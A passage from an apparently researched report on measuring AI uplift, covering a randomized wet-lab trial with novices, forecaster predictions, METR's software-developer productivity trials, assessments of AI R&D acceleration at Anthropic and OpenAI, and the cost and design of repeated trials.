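The trial had five tasks. Participants began by measuring very small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The last task was measuring an amount of RNA. Hong and colleagues, who ran the trial, decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing all three core tasks, because someone who fails at any of them cannot make a virus from scratch.

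Participants received a goal for each task and had to find a procedure themselves, figure out the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use any current model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

These conditions were harder than real life in one respect, because participants could not ask anyone for help. Staff blocked email and messaging apps and allowed people to read online forums but not to post. The conditions were easier in other respects, because the laboratory and its supplies were already there and participants did not have to link the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that people who passed could set up a laboratory or carry out such a project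 by themselves.

### How many people finished

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI made no difference, about 76% of trials like this would produce a result at least this favourable to AI (P = 0.759).

| Task | With AI | Without AI |
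|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, with a difference of 13.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly −2 to 29, P = 0.059). People with AI also needed fewer attempts and succeeded about six days earlier on average. That average counts people who never succeeded as still working when the trial ended, so part of the six days comes from the AI group's higher success rate.

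Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without it, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). This result is weaker than it looks, because the people who kept attending may have differed between the groups. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, reasoning that each task measures a different skill.

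### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

So few people completed the core tasks that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%. The confidence interval is wide for the same reason. It ranges from AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters to AI raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. They calculate that, with the control group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If the odds had doubled, about 12% of the AI group would have finished, and a policymaker worried about misuse might well care about that increase.

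After the trial, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in a Bayesian model to learn more from them. The model treats AI's effects on different tasks as related but not identical, and it allows for differences in participants' skill. It estimates that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this interval. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

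For the three core tasks together, the model's estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), although the observed ratio was below 1. The estimate is higher because the model also uses results from the individual tasks, most of which went better with AI. Combining results this way is reasonable if AI helps with laboratory work in general, but misleading if AI helps with some tasks and hinders others.

The trial is therefore evidence against a very large uplift, but a modest one remains quite likely. If 6.6% of people could finish without AI and the true ratio were 1.4, about 9% would finish with it, or between two and three more people in every hundred.

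### Progress short of completion

Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group completed each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them, and behind only at the final step of molecular cloning. (Active Site's shorter summary counts 17 steps, with the AI group ahead at 16.)

The steps are far from independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, and the same people attempted several tasks. Chance could therefore produce such a lopsided result more easily than it could with independent steps, where the result would be nearly impossible. The researchers' separate analysis of how far each person got is a better guide because it takes the order of the steps into account. It gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

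Part of the AI group's advantage came from getting started. More of its members began each task, and they submitted their first requests for materials sooner. The researchers had also set milestones in advance that came late in each task. The AI group did better on these in every task except virus production, where it was slightly behind.

### How participants used the models

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but use varied widely, and some hardly used the models at all. 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph can show a problem that a beginner cannot name. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. A video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to explain in text.

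Between the trial's second and last weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the AI group's disappointment to the models and not just to the difficulty of the work.

### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts what the trial would find. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the forecasts with the results.

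| Median forecast for all three core tasks | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists were furthest from the actual rates, mostly because they expected beginners to do well with or without AI. They expected an uplift of only 10 percentage points, close to the superforecasters' 8. In relative terms, they expected the smallest uplift of any group, a ratio of about 1.3, which happens to match the Bayesian estimate for the core tasks. There were only 17 virologists, so none of these comparisons is precise.

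Parry and colleagues conclude that AI was less useful than forecasters had expected. The trial clearly contradicts the forecast that 27% of people with AI would finish, since the 95% confidence interval around the actual rate runs from about 2% to 13%. It is less clear that forecasters were wrong about the uplift itself, because their two median forecasts imply an uplift ratio of about 2.3, which lies inside the trial's confidence interval. Their clearest mistake was underestimating how hard the tasks would be.

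The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the results may not account for the whole change.

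Forecasters gave a median outbreak risk of 0.7% when asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with AI and 5% of people without it finished. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double their risk estimate, presumably because an outbreak also depends on motives, materials and other things the trial did not measure. They did not expect such a result soon, and their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

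### Bad advice in the cloning task

In November 2026, after those forecasts, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published the most informative follow-up to the trial. They reanalyzed the cloning task, the only one where the AI group had done worse than the control group.

By their count, 31 people in the AI group failed because their plans were unworkable, while 17 had workable plans but failed at the lab work.

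Among everyone with a workable plan, 41% succeeded. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 59%, but even the low end is well above the 16% success rate for the whole AI group. Many beginners could do the physical work when they had a workable plan.

The models often gave wrong advice about which pieces of DNA to use, but it is less clear whether AI misled people who would otherwise have chosen correctly. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates, which suggests that AI neither improved nor worsened the choice. However, that comparison uses the original count of requests, which Rodriguez and colleagues corrected only for the AI group. Recoding the control group's notebooks the same way would give a fairer comparison.

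### Newer models on the same task

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models' advice on the cloning task became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. Newer models recommended the correct pieces and method where older ones had recommended the wrong ones, and they no longer made several of the mistakes that had most hindered participants.

This is good evidence that the trial's cloning result is out of date, but it does not show how many beginners would now succeed, because they would still have to follow the advice and do the bench work. Choosing from a short list of DNA pieces is also a narrow problem. The best model of October 2026 failed most of the time on the broader planning tasks in *BenchBench-Cloning*. *BenchBench-Cloning* concludes that experts still need to review protocols written by models.

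Results about language models often go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 newer models. They found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened significantly. Most of the effects that disappeared were errors that newer models no longer make, such as miscounting letters or inventing references. The study tested models, not people using them, so its percentages don't apply directly to the laboratory trial. But wrong advice about DNA pieces is the kind of error that tends to disappear in newer models, while a beginner's lack of practice at the bench does not depend on the model.

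### A pilot at Los Alamos and the UK institute's studies

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory also tested novices in a real laboratory. It was much smaller than Active Site's trial, with five people in each group and a task that took three days. One group had ChatGPT with the o1 model, and the other had only the internet. According to *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, three of the five people with AI completed the task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After everyone had the chance to try again, the AI group had one more person who had completed the task than the other group.

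With groups this small, the AI group would do at least this well on the first attempt about a quarter of the time even if AI made no difference. The pilot is more useful for showing how AI can mislead a beginner in a laboratory. An expert would have ignored the advice to press a red button that did not exist, but the volunteers had never seen the equipment and became confused. As the commentary points out, such a confident mistake can waste hours of laboratory work or tempt someone to improvise unsafely.

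The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) gives a more positive picture of what novices can do. In one comparison, non-experts wrote plans for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan that those with only the internet had (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute does not give the underlying success rates, so the practical size of the effect is uncertain. An odds ratio of 4.7 would raise a success rate of 10% to about 34%, or a success rate of 50% to about 82%.

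The institute also reports that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. It gives no results for a control group in the laboratory, so it is unclear how much AI contributed to their success. In Active Site's trial, 55% of the control group grew cells without AI, although the researchers had expected this task to be difficult for beginners.

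The link between use and success is also hard to interpret. Heavy users may have been more determined to begin with, and so might have done better anyway. Hong and colleagues found no significant link of this kind in cell culture. Their odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, but the confidence interval, from 0.71 to 2.73, is too wide to contradict the institute's finding.

### Why the two biology trials differ

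AI raised novices' odds of a correct answer about fourfold in Zhang and colleagues' trial, and the institute's result for written plans is similar. No effect in Active Site's trial was nearly as large. Even in cell culture and virus production, the core tasks where AI seemed to help, the odds of success were only about 1.8 and 1.6 times as high with AI.

Low statistical power explains why Active Site's trial could not confirm a modest uplift, but it probably does not explain the whole difference between the two trials. When success rates are compared instead of odds, accuracy in the computer-based trial rose about 3.4-fold, above the upper limit of 2.62 for a typical laboratory task. The comparison is rough because the trials' uncertainty ranges overlap slightly and because success rates cannot triple on a task that more than half of the control group completes.

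The main outcome required success at three tasks, but this does not explain the difference either. Few people succeed at all three, which makes the estimate noisy, but the requirement should not hide a relative uplift. If AI raised the success rate by a quarter on each of three unrelated tasks, the share of people who completed all three would nearly double.

Both groups lacked physical skill, which is the explanation people mention most often. This certainly kept success rates low, but it would not by itself cancel out an advantage from AI. Suppose AI doubled the number of people with a workable plan from 20 to 40 in every hundred, and 40% of those people succeeded at the bench. Eight in a hundred would then succeed without AI and 16 with it. Poor bench skills would reduce the difference from 20 percentage points to 8, but AI would still double the success rate. In the real cloning task,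 the AI group's success rate was slightly lower than the control group's, so something must also have gone wrong before the bench work.

Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because beginners usually learn sterile technique and how to judge cell health from a mentor. But it was the core task where most people succeeded and where AI gave the largest gain in percentage points. Cloning depended more on analysis that a model could in principle do by itself, yet AI gave no measurable help there. Jia and colleagues argue more generally that people overrate basic laboratory skills as a barrier, noting that thousands of high-school students learn them each year. They consider expert judgement about unfamiliar failures a much more serious obstacle, and Active Site's trial did not test that judgement separately.

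Poor elicitation probably contributed. People in the computer-based trial started from an expert-written question that already described much of the problem. People in the laboratory had to notice that something was wrong and decide what to tell the model. Hong and colleagues suggest that four hours of training may not have been enough to teach them this. However, the novices in the computer-based trial also used the models imperfectly and still improved a great deal, so clumsy use alone does not prevent uplift.

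Wrong answers and the difference in what the trials measured seem to explain the most. In a written test, a participant can submit a model's correct answer as it is, and a wrong answer affects only the score for that question. In a laboratory, the answer is the start of several days of work, and one mistake in the plan can make all of it useless. The models of mid-2025 often made such mistakes in the cloning task. The computer-based trial had an exception that this account only partly explains. AI gave no measurable benefit on the trial's longest task, a six-part design exercise, even though the task involved no laboratory work.

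A future trial could separate these explanations by adding a third group that receives a correct written plan but no AI. If that group did much better than the control group, planning would be the main obstacle, and a model that gives reliable advice could provide a large uplift. If the group did no better, a correct plan would not be enough, and AI would have to help people with the bench work.

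## Repeated trials with software developers

Researchers ran each of the biology trials above only once, with the models available at the time. In software development, the evaluation organisation METR has run the same kind of trial twice, first in early 2025 and again from August 2025, as AI coding tools improved. Software is convenient for repeated trials because the tasks are harmless and take hours instead of weeks, and developers would be doing them anyway. But METR considers the second result unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

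### Assigning tasks instead of people

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. The 16 participants worked on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. They had an average of five years' experience with their own project, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid the participants $150 an hour.

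Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was not allowed, they could still use search engines. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and the 246 tasks took two hours on average.

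Each developer worked both with and without AI, like the first cohort in Zhang and colleagues' biology trial, so the result depends little on who was faster to begin with. Unlike that cohort, the developers could not predict their condition, because the coin flip came only after they had listed a task. The design still shares two of the biology trial's weaknesses: only 16 people took part, and what a developer learned from AI on one task could help on a later task without it.

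The effect is the percentage change in the time a task takes:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A value of −50% means that AI halves the time, and +100% means that AI doubles it. Becker and colleagues estimated S at +19%, so developers took longer when they could use AI. The unadjusted ratio of average times gave +34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the forecasts developers made before the coin flip. The +19% estimate adjusts for this.

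### Why the developers thought they were faster

| Source of the estimate | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| Developers, forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. But they misjudged how AI changed those times. A developer who had just spent two hours on a task with AI never saw how long it would have taken without AI, whereas the researchers could estimate this by averaging over many tasks.

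Developers also logged the task times themselves, so METR was comparing their impressions with their own records. But logging the hours spent on one task is much easier than judging how AI affected dozens of tasks. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown when they measured the outcome in other ways.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They were also idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that AI made the work less effortful, which may make it feel faster, but the evidence is unclear on whether developers accepted slower work in exchange for less effort.

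Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their code very well, while the AI was unreliable, struggled with large projects and lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge. The trial was too small to test these explanations separately. Several of them apply mainly to experts working on mature software, so the result is weak evidence about beginners or people starting new projects.

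### Earlier trials that found gains

Most earlier experiments had found that AI helped programmers. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), programmers wrote a simple web server as quickly as they could, and those with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot were 56% faster. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) found a 21% speedup in a trial inside a company. Becker and colleagues object that such trials use artificial tasks. A basic web server is also probably similar to many programs in the AI's training data. The results need not conflict, because AI could speed up writing a common program from scratch and slow down an expert who is changing familiar code.

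Other studies followed developers in their ordinary work and found that AI increased output by 14% to 51%. They measured output by counting lines of code, commits (saved changes) or pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project). These counts can rise even if developers get no more done, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose and developers may split one change into several.

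METR's trial shows how misleading such counts can be. With AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. Since the tasks took 19% longer, the developers produced roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked (1.47 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 1.24). A company that counted only lines of code would have concluded that AI had made them more productive. Some of the extra lines may have been useful, such as additional tests, so time is not a perfect measure of productivity either.

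### The second round

METR published the results of its second round in February 2026. It had recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. By then, many developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

| | First round | Second round, returning developers | Second round, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
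| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in task time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both second-round estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. The evidence of a change between rounds is somewhat stronger. If +19% and −18% are treated as independent estimates with 95% intervals, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Better tools are a likely reason, but six of the original developers also did not take part, the pay was lower, and those who returned had had more time to learn how to use AI.

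The estimated gain was smaller for new developers than for returning ones, even though some of the new developers worked on smaller and newer projects, where Becker and colleagues had expected AI to be more useful. The difference could easily be due to chance. It could also reflect who agreed to take part and what work they submitted.

### Developers who would not work without AI

More developers than before declined to join the second round because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR thinks the lower pay contributed, but higher expectations of AI were the main reason. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish "in just 2 hours" but that would otherwise take 20.

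For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six take two hours each with or without AI, and the other four take five hours each by hand but only one hour with AI. All ten would take 32 hours without AI and 16 with it, a saving of 50%. If the developer leaves three of the four tasks that suit AI out of the trial, the remaining seven take 17 hours without AI and 13 with it, so the measured saving falls to 24%. The coin flip cannot correct this, because it only assigns tasks that are included in the trial.

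METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI sped up these developers' work. This is plausible, but it assumes that the tasks developers held back were the ones where AI would actually have helped most. In the first round, developers believed that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. A developer who expects to save 18 hours on a task is unlikely to be completely wrong, but AI may have been less helpful than developers expected on some of the tasks they held back.

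After the coin flip, some developers were also less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the longest tasks, the average time without AI would be too low, and the study would underestimate the time AI saved. Some developers also said the quality of their finished work depended on whether they had used AI.

Agents made time harder to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. If a developer supervises three agents for an hour, it is unclear whether each task took an hour or 20 minutes. This way of working is becoming common. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of people using Codex ran at least three agents at once at some point each week.

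METR has proposed several changes to the design, but each has a cost:

| Design | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay | More people may agree to give up AI | They capture less of ordinary work |
| Set tasks for everyone | Developers can't hold tasks back | The tasks are less realistic |
| Each developer works entirely with or without AI | Developers have less reason to choose tasks by whether they suit AI | More may refuse to join, and statistical power is lower |
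| Records of everyday AI use | Nobody has to give up AI | No random comparison |

As a tool becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it, and those who still are may be the people it helps least. Measured uplift could then stay flat or fall while the real uplift grows. Trials with novices in biology have less of this problem, because researchers set the tasks and participants don't have an established way of working with AI. But even novices may become reluctant to spend weeks without tools they use for everything else.

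People may also get out of practice at working without AI. One developer in METR's trial compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers may then take longer without AI than they did before they started using it. If so, a trial would correctly measure how much they now depend on AI, but it would overstate how much faster they have become since they started using it. This bias would work in the opposite direction to the selection problem.

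In early December 2026, METR still featured the 2025 trial on its front page and listed no newer round there.

### Estimates without a control group

When a control group is no longer practical, evaluators can ask people how much AI helps them. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked separately about speed, meaning how long tasks take, and value, meaning how worthwhile the results are to the person or their team. These can differ considerably. Someone who uses AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take works ten times as fast, but gains little value if nobody needed the other nine.

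People are poor judges of what AI does for them, and asking them better questions does not solve this. That month, METR also reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

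Another approach is to infer productivity from output. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa considered how much research output would rise if Anthropic's staff were producing eight times as much code as before. In a standard economic formula, output is C^β × N^(1−β), where C is coding, N is all other work and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If β is 0.5 and C rises eightfold, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If β is 0.25, it rises by a factor of about 1.7.

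Both results assume that the new code is as good as the old code and no wordier. METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt this, since developers using AI wrote more lines of code but worked more slowly. The formula also assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, such as deciding which experiments to run. Kwa says that the conclusion is a personal opinion and that others at METR disagree with it.

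Evaluators can also compare what people and agents achieve for the same money. In July 2026, METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, a baseline for judging the agents. This comparison doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but it covers one narrow problem with a result that is easy to measure.

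### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure AI's effect on a company's research. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

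Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

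The pattern could also be a single jump instead of a lasting increase in speed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise unchanged progress, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't use those models, so they can't easily check the argument.

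The assessment compares Anthropic's rate of progress with its own past rate. A faster rate doesn't establish uplift, because other things changed too and the comparison doesn't show how fast the company would have progressed without AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. That removes one important alternative explanation, but others remain, such as better ideas from researchers.

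METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right and progress doubled, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI sped it up by a factor of about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). If progress was only 1.3 times as fast as before, the factor would be about 1.2. Both estimates depend on expert judgement about the 80%, whereas a randomized trial would estimate AI's contribution directly.

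Readers can't fully check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers progress faster. The public evidence also relies on increasingly saturated benchmarks, and METR is uncertain how well the results apply to real-world work. The assessment is good evidence that Anthropic's models were improving faster, but much weaker evidence of how much AI contributed.

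### OpenAI's record of completed tasks

OpenAI measures how often agents complete the tasks that its researchers give them. Its latest figures come from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

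In an earlier report in the same series, from September, OpenAI explained that an AI classifier judged whether an agent had succeeded and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. The analysis covered only tasks with a clear outcome, which may be easier for agents than open-ended ones.

Better agents are probably the main reason for the increase, but researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over. According to the September report, researchers had begun using agents much more for monitoring and technical help. Suppose they gave agents only two kinds of task, with fixed success rates of 79% and 25%. If the easier kind grew from 10% to 40% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from about 30% to 47% even though the agents had not improved. Changes in the mix of tasks could also hide real improvement, because people tend to try harder tasks as they come to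 trust a tool. OpenAI could separate these explanations by running old and new agents on the same set of past tasks.

Even a real improvement in agents doesn't show how much time researchers save, because someone still has to explain the task, check the result and redo the work if the agent fails. If an agent succeeds with probability p on a task that would take a person T hours, and a failed attempt is worth nothing, delegating saves time only when explaining and checking take less than p × T hours. For a three-hour task, this limit is about 41 minutes at a 23% success rate and 83 minutes at 46%. The same improvement could therefore save one researcher a lot of time and another none, depending on how hard their results are to check.

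The effect on research as a whole is even harder to establish. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments as they used agents more, but the company's computing power also grew a great deal, which allows more experiments with or without agents. Johnston and colleagues found that nearly everyone at OpenAI now uses Codex, so the company has few non-users to compare with users. It could instead randomly assign some tasks to its newest agent and others to an older one. Researchers would probably accept that more readily than working without AI, but the trial would measure only how much more the newer agent helps than the older one.

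## The cost and timing of repeated trials

A laboratory trial is much harder to repeat than METR's trial with software developers. It occupies a laboratory for weeks and its staff for much longer, and newer models may replace the tested models before it ends. In his February 2026 post for METR, Luca Righetti proposed a way to keep such trials useful without running one for every new model.

### Benchmarks for every release, trials twice a year

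AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release, according to Righetti. The 2025 laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, and four new frontier models came out in that time. Righetti therefore suggests that developers keep running benchmarks on every model while researchers run in-depth trials on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year at first and more often later. Each trial would cover several models and help show what benchmark scores at the time meant for real users. Until the benchmarks saturate, evaluators could compare a new model's scores with those of the models in the last trial. They could cautiously expect similar uplift if the scores were about the same, and would have more reason to worry if the new model scored far higher.

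Under this plan, people would use some models for months before anyone had tested them in a trial. Righetti accepts this only where a release is meaningfully reversible. If a company runs a model on its own servers and a trial shows that the safeguards are too weak, the company can tighten them. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely.

The plan fails for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model and remove its safeguards. Righetti adds that it also fails if the stakes between trials are intolerably high or the next trial is too far away. A developer that wants to publish weights could first offer the model through its own servers and wait for a trial. That release would still be only partly reversible, because tighter safeguards do not erase what users have already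 learned.

If trials started every six months, a model released the day after one began could not be tested until the next. Participants would then need two months to finish, so the first trial evidence about the model would arrive at least eight months after its release. Analysis adds to the delay. The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results almost six months later, although researchers can brief developers and governments before they publish. Paskov and colleagues describe a general conflict between speed and rigour. A careful study of long tasks can take months or years from design to completion, and the question it was meant to answer may have changed by then.

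### What a trial costs

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Righetti calls this comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks and gives estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The trial cost about two-thirds as much as LAB-Bench but nearly five times as much as the VCT.

A benchmark also costs little to run again on the next model. Righetti acknowledges this but argues that much of a biology benchmark's value lay in showing that models had not yet overtaken experts, and models now beat most benchmarks within months. If each benchmark serves that purpose for six months, replacing it twice a year would cost $0.8 million at the VCT's price or $5.8 million at LAB-Bench's. Two laboratory trials a year would cost $3.8 million, so trials would compete on cost only with expensive benchmarks.

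The assumption favours trials, because a benchmark that models have beaten can still identify the strongest model until it saturates. Trial results also go out of date, as Rodriguez and colleagues showed for the cloning task.

The $1.9 million also paid for a trial that was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate, which would take about 700 people. But another trial of the same size would have about an 86% chance of detecting a larger uplift of 15 percentage points, which Righetti mentions as something a future trial might find. Trials on this budget could therefore give a fairly reliable warning of large uplift, but uplift could still be growing slowly even if several trials in a row found no significant difference.

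### Fixed costs and scarce staff

According to Righetti, most of a trial's costs are fixed, and once researchers have recruited participants, they can easily give them another model. That is true if everyone in the AI group can use any model, as in the 2025 trial. Such a trial measures the combined effect of all the available models, which is enough to show whether novices have become more capable. A company that needs a result for its own model has to pay for a separate group that uses only that model.

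Righetti thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money, especially people who can organize a trial. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, including designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. At that pace, two trials a year would require at least eight people working on overlapping trials. Righetti expects later trials to be quicker because the team has learned a lot about running them. But some work will recur in different forms, such as teaching novices to use the latest models well and searching hundreds of pages of conversations for bad advice.

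Righetti would like AI companies to pool funds for such trials, or government AI institutes to run them, and he wants dedicated teams that stay together between trials. He has first-hand experience of the work, but his post also advertises jobs at Active Site.

These figures cover only one danger, novices learning laboratory work. Righetti expects trials of other dangers to be much harder. To test whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons, for example, researchers would have to recruit teams of specialists and define success in research that nobody has done. Testing for several dangers twice a year would cost far more than $3.8 million.

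### Testing three models at once

Suppose researchers want a separate result for each of three models, and 75 people per group, about the number Hong and colleagues planned, gives enough precision. Three separate trials would need 3 × (75 + 75) = 450 people. A single trial in which all three models share a control group would need 4 × 75 = 300.

Researchers can reduce the total further by enlarging the control group, because it is part of all three comparisons. If n people use each model and m people are in the control group, the variance of each estimated uplift is

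σ² × (1/n + 1/m)

where σ² is the variance of individual results. Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints*, give the standard rule for trials of k treatments, which is to make the control group √k times as large as each treatment group. With three models, m is about 1.73 × n. The trial then matches the precision of two groups of 75 with about 59 people per model and 103 controls, or 280 in total.

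The last column of the table uses invented costs of $1.3 million per trial plus $4,000 per participant, so a trial with 150 people would cost $1.9 million.

| Design | People per model | Control group | Total people | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate trials | 75 | 75 in each trial | 450 | $5.7 million |
| One trial, equal groups | 75 | 75 | 300 | $2.5 million |
| One trial, larger control group | 59 | 103 | 280 | $2.4 million |

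Combining the three trials saves $3.2 million, mostly by paying the fixed costs once. Only $0.6 million comes from needing 150 fewer people. The real saving would probably be smaller, since a team that ran three trials in a row could reuse its tasks and equipment. A combined trial might also need more space. Even with two groups, Hong and colleagues split participants between morning and afternoon sessions so that everyone would fit.

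The calculation assumes that all three models are available from the start, that nobody drops out or cheats, and that individual results vary equally in every group. The last assumption rarely holds when the outcome is success or failure. If 12% of people succeed without AI and 27% with it, as forecasters expected in the laboratory trial, results vary more in the AI groups. The best design then has about 69 people per model and 90 controls, or 297 in total, so enlarging the control group reduces the number of participants needed by almost nothing.

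If the shared control group happens to be unusually weak, all three models will look more helpful than they are. Three separate trials would be unlikely to err in the same direction. Comparisons between the models are also less precise, because each model has only 59 people instead of 75.

### Recruiting participants continuously

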